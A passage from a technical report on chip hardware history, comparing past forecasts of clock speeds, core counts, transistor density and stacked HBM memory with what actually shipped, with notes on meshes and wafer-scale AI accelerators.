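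Neither chip gave off enough heat to test the cooling of a stack. 3D-MAPS gave off 0.16 watts per square millimetre, and the 64-core Centip3De gave off less than 0.005 in its efficient mode. Simulations of stacked AI chips allowed 0.7 or 0.8. The prototypes show that manufacturers can connect the layers, but not that they can cool the layers at the power AI training needs.

The bonding method would also have made volume production difficult. Tezzaron joined whole wafers of cores and cache, so a manufacturer could not set aside faulty dies before stacking. If 5% of the dies on each wafer were faulty, 19% of four-layer stacks would contain at least one faulty die. Some of those stacks could still be usable if they had spare groups of cores.

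Centip3De had little to offer a buyer in 2012. Its efficiency depended on very slow cores, and a phone processor made with much newer 40-nanometre technology did about twice as much work per watt. The Michigan group calculated that its design would do more work per watt than that processor if it used 45-nanometre technology, but making such a chip would have cost far more than a university prototype.

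### A thousand cores

Chips with 1,000 small cores arrived in 2016, when the University of California, Davis built KiloCore, which had 621 million transistors. It could execute up to 1.78 trillion instructions per second. At a much lower voltage, it executed 115 billion per second on 0.7 watts, or about 6 picojoules per instruction.

KiloCore's instructions were much simpler than the floating-point operations counted in teraflops. Its cores worked on 16-bit integers, and each had room for only a short program, so programmers had to divide an application into many small tasks that passed data along. Anything larger had to go in twelve shared memories of 64 kilobytes each. KiloCore demonstrated that a thousand independent cores could run on very little power. But few customers had programs in that form, and a GPU could run large, regular programs without such a redesign.

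Epiphany-V, from the small company Adapteva, came closer to what scientific computing requires. It had 1,024 cores with 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and 64 megabytes of memory on a 16-nanometre die of 117 square millimetres. Adapteva had already calculated in 2011 that 1,024 of its earlier, simpler cores would fit on 131 square millimetres of 28-nanometre silicon and draw at most 20 watts.

Adapteva described Epiphany-V in October 2016, after sending the design to the factory but before receiving any chips. The layout was finished, so the description could establish how many cores would fit, but not how fast the chip would run or how much power it would use. DARPA funded the work, and Adapteva never put the chip on sale, most likely because of cost. A new 16-nanometre processor needs a large production run to recover its development costs, and years of software work. Nvidia already had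 both and was selling GPUs to AI developers.

### From demonstration to product

The delay between a first working chip and a product depends on which product you count. The table uses the first year customers could buy each product.

| Technology | Working research chip | Product | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh in network and video equipment | Raw, 2002 | TILE64, 2007 | 5 |
| Mesh in scientific computing | Intel's 80-core chip, 2007 | Intel's Knights Landing, 2016 | 9 |
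| Mesh in ordinary servers | Intel's 80-core chip, 2007 | Intel's Xeon Scalable, 2017 | 10 |
| DRAM stacked with TSVs, beside a processor | Samsung's DDR3 stack, 2009 | AMD graphics cards with HBM, 2015 | 6 |
| SRAM stacked with a processor | Intel's teraflop prototype, by 2009 | AMD processors with stacked cache, 2022 | 13 |

The TILE64 sold into a small market, so ten years is the better figure for a mesh in volume production. Six years may be too short for stacked DRAM, because Semiconductor Digest describes a stack from NEC, Elpida and Oki that is a few years older than Samsung's. It had eight DRAM dies and more than 1,000 TSVs.

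Knights Landing, part of Intel's Xeon Phi line, combined the two technologies that the 80-core chip was meant to test, with up to 72 cores on a mesh and 16 gigabytes of stacked DRAM beside them in the package. WikiChip traces the Xeon Phi line back to the research program behind the 80-core chip. Knights Landing could boot an ordinary operating system and run existing programs for Intel processors, which dealt with the software problem that Kay raised. Intel still discontinued the line within a few years, as customers with highly parallel work mostly chose GPUs.

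Much of the delay came after engineers had shown that the hardware worked. Customers began buying stacked DRAM once graphics processors needed more bandwidth than ordinary memory could supply. They could use it without rewriting their programs, whereas a mesh of simple cores required rewriting unless each core could run its own copy of a program. An estimate of when a new kind of chip will arrive therefore has to include time for software and demand to develop, and a successful prototype doesn't show how long either will take.

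Researchers have barely begun to test DRAM stacked directly on a powerful processor. Centip3De was supposed to test DRAM in the stack, but at a tiny fraction of the heat an AI processor gives off. A prototype that ran at realistic power would be equivalent to Intel's 2007 chip, and the lags in the table suggest that volume production would follow six to thirteen years later. A company with urgent demand and ready software could be quicker.

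## How forecasts of core counts and clock speeds turned out

Most of the forecasts of clock speeds and core counts that engineers made between 1999 and 2011 were for years that have now passed. Short-range forecasts were close. Forecasts for ten or more years ahead were usually too high, some by a factor of two and some by a factor of more than a hundred, although a few modest forecasts for ordinary processors were fairly accurate.

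The ITRS contains the longest series of forecasts. Borkar forecast core counts for 2012 and 2014 at an Intel conference in September 2006, according to The Register's *Intel orders software makers to obey Moore's Law* (2006). He gave more figures at the Stanford workshop that December. The press also reported forecasts of 30 GHz for 2010 from Intel's technology chief, Pat Gelsinger, and 1,000 cores for 2014 from Tilera's founder, Agarwal.

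In the table, the error is the forecast divided by the actual value, so an error above 1 means the forecast was too high. Except in rows about servers, the actual clock speed is the highest of any Intel desktop processor on sale that year. IBM's mainframe processors were faster, at 5.2 GHz in 2010. Using that speed instead would lower that year's errors by about a quarter.

| Year named | Forecast by | Value forecast | Actual value | Error |
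|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | ITRS, 1999 | 2.1 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 1.05 |
| 2010 | ITRS, 2001 | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.0 |
| 2010 | Gelsinger, 2002 | 30 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 7.7 |
| 2010 | ITRS, 2005 | 15.1 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.9 |
| 2012 | Borkar, 2006 | 12 large or 144 small cores | 10 large, 60 small | 1.2, 2.4 |
| 2014 | Borkar, 2006 | 24 large or 288 small cores | 18 large, 61 small | 1.3, 4.7 |
| 2014 | Agarwal, 2007 | 1,000 cores | 72 (Tilera), 1,024 (PEZY) | 14, 1.0 |
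| About 2014 | Borkar, 2006 | 64 cores on 100 mm² | 4 cores on 122 mm² | 20 |
| 2015 | Stanford workshop, 2006 | 256 cores at 7 GHz | 18 cores at 2.5 GHz | 14, 2.8 |
| 2015 | ITRS, 2011 | 16 processor cores | 18 | 0.9 |
| 2015 | Borkar, 2007 | 100 billion transistors on 300 mm² | 7.4 billion (2016) | 14 |
| 2015 | ITRS, 2005 | 33.4 GHz | 4.4 GHz | 7.6 |
| 2016 | ITRS, 2001 | 28.8 GHz | 4.4 GHz | 6.5 |
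| 2020 | ITRS, 2005 | 73.1 GHz | 5.3 GHz | 14 |
| 2020 | ITRS, 2007 | 12.8 GHz | 5.3 GHz | 2.4 |
| 2020 | ITRS, 2011 | 1,460 engines in a phone chip | 20 | 73 |
| 2022 | ITRS, 2007 | 220 teraflops in a console | 12 | 18 |
| 2022 | ITRS, 2011 | Over 70 teraflops in a console | 12 | 6 |
| 2026 | ITRS, 2011 | 5,903 engines in a phone chip | 22 (2025) | 270 |

### Why the clock forecasts failed

Until 2000, the ITRS assumed that clock speed would double with each manufacturing generation, as it had in the past. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) explains that a factor of about 1.4 had come from faster transistors and another 1.4 from pipelining, in which designers split the work on each instruction into more, shorter steps so that each clock cycle has less to do. An inverter delay is the time one simple gate takes to switch four copies of itself. A clock cycle lasted 32 inverter delays in the 180-nanometre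 generation and 24 to 26 in the next.

The number of inverter delays in a clock cycle could not keep falling. Storing the result at the end of each cycle takes two or three delays however short the cycle is, and a clean clock pulse needs at least six to eight. The roadmap's 2001 edition therefore put the limit at about 12 delays per cycle, after which clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistors improved. Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap, gives the resulting forecast of 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

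The 2005 ITRS assumed that transistor delay would fall by about 14.7% a year. Clock speeds would therefore rise by 17.2% a year (1 ÷ (1 − 0.147) = 1.172), from 9.3 GHz in 2007 to 73.1 GHz in 2020.

Other tables in the same edition were hard to reconcile with that. In them, a large processor's power stayed at 198 watts from 2008 to 2020, while its clock speed rose 6.7-fold and its supply voltage fell only from 1.0 to 0.7 volts. Power is proportional to the capacitance (the charge the circuits must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. Circuits a quarter as long and wide have about a quarter of the capacitance each, but 16 times as many fit on the die, so the total capacitance rises fourfold. Power would therefore grow by 4 × 0.49 × 6.7, or about 13 times, to roughly 2,600 watts, unless most of the chip sat idle. A reader could have done this calculation in 2005.

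Clock speeds had already stalled. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) notes that Intel reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004 and that commercial processors had not doubled that speed ten years later. Gelsinger's forecast, which the article also quotes, had allowed for a slowdown. Speeds had been doubling about every 18 months, and his figure required a doubling only about every two years. By December 2006, Naffziger (2006) was explaining to other engineers why the increases had levelled off.

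Intel's fastest desktop clock speed rose by about 2% a year from 2005 to 2020, or 1.4-fold in total. The 2005 edition projected 14-fold growth over that period, starting from a 2005 value that was already 1.4 times the real speed, so its forecast for 2020 was 14 times the real speed. The 1999 edition forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, a speed that processor makers were reaching that year, according to Design & Reuse (2001). The 2001 edition forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010, but no processor on sale in 2026, 16 years later, comes near that speed.

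### Targets or predictions

In *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Sebastian Nickel compared the editions and found projected growth of 17% a year until 2005, 8% in the 2007 edition and about 4% in 2011. He was unsure how to interpret the last figure because the measure had changed. The 2011 chapter allows up to 25% per generation, which is about 8% a year if a generation lasts three years. Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* gives 4% as the likely rate for 2013 and later.

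A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises steeply if designers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on. This makes it hard to keep lowering the supply voltage, as designers had done to limit power use while clock speeds rose. Nickel points out that Robert Dennard and colleagues described the leakage problem in their 1974 paper on how to shrink transistors. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors judged that it would remain manageable until 2004, the year clock speeds stalled.

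Nickel found the forecasts puzzling because the roadmaps also discussed leakage. The 2003 and 2005 editions gave four reasons why the clock could not keep doubling every generation, but the committee added a limit on the chip's total power only in 2007. Nickel wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether the earlier numbers were failed predictions or ambitious targets that the committee abandoned when it had to. Most wrote back about the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He added that predicting the future was difficult and that betting against Moore's Law was "often a losing game".

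Dennard's answer suggests why a committee might publish numbers it doubted. A supplier that prepares for fast growth that never comes has wasted some research money, but one that is unprepared when growth does come may lose its customers. Nickel likewise concluded that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

Judging by Kahng's account, the 2007 forecast of 8% growth in clock speeds was at least partly a target. The committee saw that product clock speeds were flattening, but its members felt that forecasting no growth would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed. To keep power flat with 8% growth, they had to assume that the share of the chip switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, a reduction that Kahng calls "magic".

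The earlier ITRS frequency figures are better understood as a measure of what transistors could do. According to EDACafe (2020), the IRDS, which succeeded the ITRS, later wrote that transistors could easily have run circuits at tens of gigahertz. But the industry had to choose between higher frequencies and more transistors, and it chose more transistors. Still, the 2005 table listed its values under "Chip Frequency", so readers had good reason to take them as product forecasts.

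Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a chart of processor clock speeds. Its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, lists historical data for 1976 to 1999 and ITRS projections for 2001 to 2016. The projections, which cover more than a third of the period on the chart, turned out to be wrong.

### Cores on ordinary processors

Borkar's conference talk described a 100-watt chip for 2012 with 4 billion transistors. It could hold 12 cores like the Pentium 4's, 48 medium cores or 144 copies of the original Pentium core. A 2014 chip could hold twice as many of each. The Register reported that he did not mean this as an exact roadmap.

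Intel later sold chips at both extremes, some with a few large cores and others with many small ones. Its largest ordinary server processor had 10 cores in 2012 and 18 in 2014, fairly close to Borkar's forecasts of 12 and 24. The first Xeon Phi, in 2012, had 60 cores descended from the original Pentium's and about 5 billion transistors, but it drew more than 200 watts. Customers had less use for small cores, and Intel had hardly increased their number by 2014. It did not offer 288 small cores in one server package until the mid-2020s, and it spread them over several dies.

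The 2011 edition's model for processors was the most accurate of these forecasts. It started with four cores in 2007 and doubled the number every four years, because of limits on power and on how well software could use more cores. That gives 16 cores in 2015, when Intel's largest server processor had 18. Kahng found in 2013 that the core count was still accurate but that server dies had grown to about 530 square millimetres, twice the modelled size. Intel's 18-core die measured about 660 square millimetres, so it had less than half the forecast number of cores per square millimetre.

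Others expected core counts to double much faster. Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution* described an industry that was doubling them every 18 months. At that rate, four cores in 2007 would have become about 160 in 2015.

Agarwal used the same rate. In *tilera chips* (2009), a blog's copy of another article, he calls a doubling every 18 months the hope of the industry. Two years earlier, he had said, "By 2014, you will see a 1,000-core chip coming out," in the news report *Start-up sees 1,000 "brains" on one microchip* (2007), which MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists as a Scientific American article. At that rate, Tilera's 64 cores would pass 1,000 after four doublings, or six years, which would be in 2013, a year before his date.

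His forecast was about the industry, but people soon treated it as a promise about Tilera's own chips. Lundquist (2007), in *Mr. 1000 core chip meets Mr. one tenth watt chip*, wrote that the company was talking about hitting 1,000 processors by 2014. Three years later, a commenter on angry tapir's Slashdot item *Intel Talks 1000-Core Processors* repeated this. The company's own announcement, Tilera (2007), said that the architecture could scale to thousands of cores but gave definite plans only for 36-core and 120-core versions. The largest chip Tilera sold had 72 cores.

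Agarwal's forecast came true as a statement about the industry. In 2014 the Japanese company PEZY Computing released the PEZY-SC, a 1,024-core processor that went into a few small supercomputers. It predates the University of California's KiloCore, which people often call the first chip with 1,000 cores. But such chips were not common, and anyone who had planned around the forecast would have expected them to be.

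The figures from the Stanford workshop were assumptions for a design exercise. In *Technology and Circuits for On-Chip Networks*, Albonesi, Bergman and colleagues assumed a 400-square-millimetre, 22-nanometre die with 256 cores and a clock cycle of 150 picoseconds, or about 7 GHz. Intel's 22-nanometre server processor of 2015 had 18 cores rated at 2.5 GHz. Multiplying the assumed core count by the assumed clock speed to estimate total throughput would have given a figure about 40 times too high.

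Borkar contributed to that exercise, but Borkar's own slides at the workshop kept the clock at 3 GHz for every generation from 65 to 16 nanometres, which was the best long-range clock forecast in this group. The slides also projected that the number of cores on a 100-square-millimetre die would double each generation, from 4 to 64. Intel's 14-nanometre desktop processor of 2015 still had four cores on a die of about that size. A graphics processor took up much of the die, and each core had far more than the 6 million logic transistors Borkar had allowed.

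### Transistors

In a 2007 paper, Borkar projected that a 300-square-millimetre die would hold 100 billion transistors by 2015. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* (2016) lists Nvidia's P100 graphics processor at 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, which is 7.4 billion per 300 square millimetres.

The figure of 100 billion transistors is far higher than Borkar's other figures. The same paper gives the die 1.5 billion logic transistors and about 100 megabytes of cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache would take about 5 billion, for a total of 6 or 7 billion. His conference talk forecast 8 billion transistors for 2014. His workshop slides had 3.2 billion on 100 square millimetres, or 9.6 billion on 300, at 16 nanometres, the technology used for the P100. These lower forecasts were all roughly right.

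The paper's trend began with a billion transistors per 300 square millimetres in 2001 and doubled every two years. Intel's Pentium 4 of the time had 42 million on 217 square millimetres, or 58 million per 300 square millimetres, so the trend started about 17 times too high. Its growth rate was right, since seven doublings from the Pentium 4's density give 7.4 billion transistors on the same area in 2015, a density the P100 reached a year later. Borkar may have meant the most transistors a die could hold with circuits packed as tightly as possible, which no processor comes close to.

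Transistor counts grew about as fast as Borkar expected, but core counts on ordinary processors fell far short of the forecast he derived from that growth. Designers used the extra transistors for larger cores, caches and graphics instead.

### Phone chips and game consoles

The 2011 projection for phones derived its processor count this way. It assumed a die of 44 to 49 square millimetres filled with "processing engines", small processors that each perform a specific function. It also held the number of transistors per engine constant, which didn't allow for engines becoming more capable. As transistors shrank, the projected number of engines therefore grew from 129 in 2011 to 1,460 in 2020 and 5,903 in 2026.

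Phone makers don't publish a count of engines in this sense. Apple's A14 chip of 2020 had 20 cores besides its six main processors, four for graphics and 16 in its neural engine. The A19 Pro of 2025 had 22. Including separate circuits for cameras, video and audio would raise these counts, but they would still be far below the thousands projected.

The committee cut the numbers in its next edition. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, by Chan, Kahng and colleagues, describes a new model checked against detailed analyses of real chips. In this model, graphics cores are counted separately and programmable processors take over some of the engines' functions. The new chart had 11 engines in 2013 instead of 266, about 61 in 2020 instead of 1,460, and about 259 in 2026 instead of 5,903. Each number is about a twenty-fourth of the old one. The committee changed what it counted but kept almost the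 same growth rate, so the new forecast was closer for 2020, but its 2026 figure was still about 12 times the A19 Pro's count.

The console figures stated how much performance would be needed. According to Kahng (2010), in *The Technology Roadmap*, the 2007 edition called for 220 teraflops on a single chip by 2022. The 2011 edition called for more than 70. The fastest console of 2022, Microsoft's Xbox Series X, had a peak of about 12 teraflops.

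The technology for 70 teraflops existed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card reached about 83 in October 2022, but its die was nearly three times the 220 square millimetres that the roadmap had assumed. The card also drew up to 450 watts and cost $1,599, more than three times as much as the console. Estimates of future hardware based on a roadmap therefore also depend on what buyers of that product will pay for. In 2013 the committee dropped its separate console model because consoles by then used much the same processors as PCs.

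### What counts as a core

Core counts were unreliable even before these forecasts. MIT Technology Review's *1,000 Cores on a Chip* (July 2006) described a chip that the small company Rapport expected to ship in mid-2007. Its thousand "cores" were simple processing elements. A year later, Agarwal was still forecasting a 1,000-core chip for 2014.

Cores are hardest to count in graphics processors. Nvidia advertises 16,896 "CUDA cores" for its H100, but each is an arithmetic unit, and 32 of them normally carry out the same instruction together on different data. These units are grouped into 132 streaming multiprocessors, each with four schedulers that issue instructions. If a core is a unit that runs its own stream of instructions, the H100 has 132 cores counting the multiprocessors, or 528 counting the schedulers.

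The 2011 edition of the roadmap projected about 552 data-processing engines for a console chip in 2022. The Xbox Series X has 52 compute units (AMD's equivalent of Nvidia's multiprocessors), which together contain 3,328 arithmetic units. The forecast was about ten times too high if each compute unit counts as an engine, and about six times too low if each arithmetic unit does.

Core counts can understate how much hardware a chip has for parallel arithmetic. Google's own AI processor, the fourth-generation TPU, has two main cores with 65,536 multipliers each. The multipliers are arranged in grids and pass numbers to their neighbours, much like a mesh, but they do not run their own programs.

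| Chip | Cores, as the maker counts them | 16-bit operations per cycle | Operations per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 (2020) | 2 | 262,000 | 131,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 16,896 | 541,000 | 32 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (2024) | 900,000 | About 14 million | About 16 |

Cerebras's wafer-scale chip has 900,000 cores, more in absolute numbers than any forecast predicted. Each core runs its own instructions, so it counts as a core even by the strict definition. The chip is a square of 46,225 square millimetres made from a whole wafer, which other makers would cut into dozens of dies.

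The WSE-3 is less of an outlier per unit of area. It has about 5,800 cores per 300 square millimetres, well above the thousand that Borkar had in mind. The first version, in 2019, had about 2,600. But the 2011 phone forecast for 2026 works out to about 134 engines per square millimetre, and the WSE-3 has only 19. It beats the forecasts mainly because it is about 57 times as large as an H100, and nobody had forecast a die of that size.

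Whether a server processor matches a core-count forecast may depend on whether cores are counted per die or per package. The forecasts of the 2000s assumed a single die. AMD has sold a 192-core processor since 2024, but its cores are spread across 12 dies of 16 cores each, joined in one package. Manufacturers can add cores to a package by adding dies, even when a single die cannot hold more.

For AI training, arithmetic operations per second are a far better measure of a chip than its core count. In the table, the H100 has 8,448 times as many cores as the TPU v4 but does only about twice as much arithmetic per cycle.

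### Where meshes are used in 2026

Meshes are most commonly used in server processors. Intel has used them in its main server line since 2017, and many processors based on Arm designs also use them, including Amazon's Graviton and Nvidia's Grace. AMD instead puts cores on small dies and connects them through a central die.

Several AI chips also use a grid. Meta's MTIA accelerators arrange their processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid, and Tenstorrent connects its cores in a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Cerebras's mesh covers the whole wafer, including the strips where manufacturers normally cut the dies apart. A wafer always has defects, so Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones. Each core takes up only about 0.05 square millimetres, so a defect wastes very little silicon. Borkar had argued in 2007 that chips with many cores could replace failing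 ones with spares.

Grids also connect separate chips. Google links its TPU v4 chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the last chip in each row connects back to the first. In a torus of 16 by 16 by 16 chips, a cut through the middle crosses 512 links. A flat 64 by 64 mesh has the same number of chips, 4,096, but only 64 links across the middle. The third dimension and the wraparound links therefore give each chip eight times as much bisection bandwidth. Nvidia instead connects the GPUs in a rack through switches, which let each GPU reach any other equally fast but require extra switch chips and cabling.

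### Computing without HBM

A chip can do without HBM if it keeps its data in SRAM next to the arithmetic units. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 48 kilobytes per core, with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. Its memory has about 1,100 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin but less than a sixth of the capacity. At about 1.1 GHz, the WSE-3 does about 16,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.8 for each byte it can fetch, compared with 208 for Rubin. Generating text for one user takes about one operation per byte, so it leaves most of Rubin's arithmetic units idle, but memory bandwidth would not be the limit on the WSE-3.

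The difficulty is that large models don't fit on one wafer or chip. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs four wafers. Groq's first processor had only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so the same model would need more than 600 of them, or half as many at 8 bits. The chips can work as a pipeline, passing only intermediate results from one to the next. This arrangement suits companies that sell fast responses to many customers, because they can keep all the chips busy.

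For training, Cerebras keeps the weights in separate cabinets of ordinary memory and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer holds the activations, calculates the gradients and sends them back to the cabinets, which update the weights. The wafer uses each weight for thousands of tokens, so the link to the cabinets can be far slower than HBM. The size of the model is then limited by the cabinets' memory, and the wafer needs only enough memory for one layer's work.

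Other designers use cheaper DRAM outside the package. Tenstorrent uses graphics-card memory, and Meta uses phone memory. Both types have much less bandwidth than HBM, so the chips rely on on-chip memory to reuse data.

SRAM has also become harder to shrink. Between the WSE-2 of 2021 and the WSE-3, the number of transistors on the wafer rose from 2.6 to 4 trillion, but the memory grew only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. Larger models will therefore need more wafers or more outside memory, even if manufacturers keep making logic denser.

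## How forecasts of stacked memory turned out

Forecasts of memory stack bandwidth have been fairly accurate, though often too low. Forecasts of how manufacturers would build the stacks have been less accurate. Finer TSVs, taller stacks and bonding without solder have all come later than planned or are yet to arrive. The record is short, since the first processor with HBM went on sale only in 2015.

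### TSVs in the industry's tables

In 2007, the ITRS published its first yearly size forecasts for dense TSVs. Its *Interconnect* (2007) labels the table of sizes a draft and takes the starting values from prototypes, because nobody was yet making such small TSVs in high volume. The 2008 update forecast that the diameter would shrink from 1.6 microns in 2008 to 1.0 in 2015, and the pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring TSVs) from 3.2 to 2.0. These figures come from *Overview Of 3D Integration Requirements*, a presentation by Arkalgud and Rudack (2009) of the industry research consortium SEMATECH. From 2009, the ITRS gave separate figures for TSVs that connect large blocks of circuitry and for finer ones that connect small blocks.

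| Edition | TSVs for | Period | Diameter (microns) | Pitch (microns) | Depth or layer thickness (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 draft | Dense connections | 2007 | 1.6–2.5 | 3.2–5.0 | 7–25 |
| | | 2015 | 0.5–0.9 | 1.0–1.7 | 5–15 |
| 2008 update | Dense connections | 2008 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| | | 2015 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2009 | Large blocks | 2009–2012 | 4–8 | 8–16 | 20–50 |
| | | 2012–2015 | 2–4 | 4–8 | 20–50 |
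| 2009 | Small blocks | 2009–2012 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 6–10 |
| | | 2012–2015 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.6–3.0 | 6–10 |
| 2015 | Large blocks | 2013–2014 | 5–10 | 10–20 | 40–100 |
| | | 2015–2018 | 2–4 | 4–8 | 30–50 |
| 2015 | Small blocks | 2015–2018 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 5–40 |
| | | 2019–2022 | 0.5–2 | 1–4 | 5–20 |

The committee moved the same TSV sizes to later years. ITRS's *Interconnect* (2009) puts TSVs of 2 to 4 microns for large blocks in 2012–2015, while ITRS's *Interconnect* (2015) puts them in 2015–2018. For small blocks, the dates for TSVs with a diameter of 1 to 2 microns moved from 2009–2012 to 2015–2018, a delay as long as the six years between the two editions.

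TSVs in actual use are wider. *Metrology Needs for TSV Fabrication* (Vartanian, Allen and colleagues) gives typical dimensions of 5 microns wide and 50 deep, to within about a factor of two. These figures are not specific to HBM, but the thickness of an HBM die leads to a similar width. SK hynix thins the dies in its 16-high HBM4 to about 50 microns. Holes much deeper than they are wide are hard to etch and fill, and the 2009 tables allowed a depth of at most 20 times the width. At that ratio, a TSV through 50 microns of silicon must be at least 2.5 microns wide, and at a ratio of 10 it must be 5. The 1-micron TSV in the 2008 update was for layers only 10 microns thick, and memory makers still use dies five times as thick.

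They also had little use for such density. Samsung said in 2016 that each die in its HBM2 had more than 5,000 TSVs. At a pitch of 2 microns, 5,000 TSVs would occupy 0.02 square millimetres of a die that measures roughly 100 square millimetres. Arkalgud and Rudack pointed out that the 2008 table covered only whole-wafer bonding and needed input from chip and system designers. The table is best read as an estimate of what a factory might manage, made before anyone knew which products would need it.

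The packaging engineer Phil Garrou reviewed the tables in 2010 in Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 16 the 2009 ITRS Interconnect Roadmap*. He had objected to the 2007 figures but found the 2009 figures much closer to reality. He still thought the finest pitches and the deepest, narrowest holes were "a bit aggressive" if the dates meant first commercial shipments. He also thought the small-block table resembled what one company, Tezzaron, could already do with whole wafers. The university prototypes of 2012 used Tezzaron's process, but HBM did not.

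Garrou's doubts were justified for processors too. The 2009 edition listed connections 10 microns apart, made without solder bumps, for 2009–2012. AMD's processors with stacked cache, which have connections 9 microns apart, went on sale in 2022, about ten years after that period ended.

### The number of layers

The 2009 edition also projected DRAM stacks of 8 to 16 layers for 2012–2015. The first HBM, in 2015, had four layers. AMD began selling accelerators with 8-layer stacks in 2017, two years after the forecast period ended. SK hynix's 16-layer HBM4 was still in customer qualification in August 2026, so the top of the range is at least 11 years late.

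The committee expected manufacturers to reach those heights by bonding whole wafers. In the 2007 edition, it judged that the alternative, placing individual dies on a wafer, became much harder beyond two layers. HBM makers nevertheless stack individual dies, which lets them discard faulty ones first, and they now mass-produce stacks with 12 layers.

*Advancement and Characterization of 3D TSV Etch Applications*, a conference abstract from October 2008, placed memory suppliers close behind image sensor makers in adopting TSVs, but left open whether DRAM or flash would use them first. DRAM makers began selling TSV stacks in about 2014. Flash makers mostly built many layers of cells on one wafer instead, which needs no TSVs between dies.

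### What shipped

The table lists the memory stacks in a selection of accelerators that customers could buy. The bandwidth per stack is each accelerator's total bandwidth divided by its number of stacks, so it is often below the maximum the memory standard allows.

| Year | Accelerator | Memory | Layers | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AMD Fury X | HBM | 4 | 1 GB | 128 GB/s |
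| 2016 | Nvidia P100 | HBM2 | 4 | 4 GB | 180 GB/s |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 (32 GB) | HBM2 | 8 | 8 GB | 225 GB/s |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | HBM2E | 8 | 16 GB | 408 GB/s |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 8 | 16 GB | 670 GB/s |
| 2023 | AMD MI300X | HBM3 | 12 | 24 GB | 660 GB/s |
| 2024 | Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 8 | 24 GB | 800 GB/s |
| 2025 | Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 12 | 36 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 12 | 36 GB | 2,400 GB/s |

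Bandwidth per stack grew fairly steadily over 11 years, by about 31% a year, or 19-fold in total. Capacity grew 36-fold, but most of that growth came early. The first HBM used 2-gigabit dies, and HBM2 replaced them with 8-gigabit dies a year later. From 2020 to 2026, capacity per stack grew by 14% a year and bandwidth by 34%.

The number of layers in HBM only tripled between 2016 and 2026, whereas Kim's law, under which layer counts double about every two years, predicted a rise from 4 to 128. KAIST TERALAB writes that the prediction held for several years, and illustrates it with flash memory as well as HBM. Flash has far more layers because its makers add them by depositing films on a wafer, while HBM makers must thin, place and bond a separate die for each layer.

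### Teralab's first roadmap

The laboratory's earlier roadmap, from when HBM2E was new, covered HBM3 to HBM5. It predicted that HBM3 would have 1,024 connections at 4 gigabits per second each, or 512 gigabytes per second in total. The HBM3 standard allowed 6.4 gigabits per second per connection, or 819 gigabytes per second in total, so the forecast was about 63 percent of the standard's maximum. The H100 ran its memory below that maximum but still reached about 5.2 gigabits per second per connection. The capacity forecast was more accurate. It was twelve layers of 16 gigabits, or 24 gigabytes, which AMD shipped in 2023, although Nvidia's first HBM3 stacks had only eight layers.

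The laboratory had extended the trend from HBM2E, whose connections already ran at 3.2 gigabits per second or more. It expected the maximum rate to reach 8 gigabits per second only with HBM5, in a 24-layer stack cooled by liquid flowing through tiny channels. Rubin's HBM4 passed that rate a generation earlier, running at about 9.4 gigabits per second with 12 layers and no such channels.

### The Hybrid Memory Cube

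A forecast can also predict a technology correctly but pick the wrong product. The Hybrid Memory Cube, which Intel and Micron showed in 2011, was built much like an HBM stack, but it exchanged data with the processor in packets over a few dozen very fast wires. These wires could cross an ordinary circuit board, so the cube needed no interposer.

The cube was ahead at first. In September 2013, Micron was sending customers 2-gigabyte samples with a bandwidth of 160 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and planned volume production for 2014. The first HBM appeared two years later with half the capacity. More than a hundred companies had joined or signed up to the cube's consortium. Its second specification, in 2014, raised the maximum bandwidth to 480 gigabytes per second. Fujitsu used the cube in a supercomputer, and Intel used a relative of it in Knights Landing.

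Micron ended its Hybrid Memory Cube line in 2018 and moved to HBM and graphics memory. The cube needed processors designed for its packet protocol, and customers had essentially one supplier. HBM was an open JEDEC standard that both SK hynix and Samsung made, and buyers of expensive graphics processors could afford the interposer it required. Micron has since caught up. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a 12-high Micron stack taken from an Nvidia system and calls Micron the third major supplier to enter the HBM market.

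A 2013 forecast that processors would soon have stacked DRAM with hundreds of gigabytes per second of bandwidth was correct. However, plans based on the Hybrid Memory Cube's roadmap would have relied on a product that disappeared despite having working samples, a published standard and large backers.

### The postponement of hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding makes a useful test because several companies gave dates for it, and the dates have moved within a short time.

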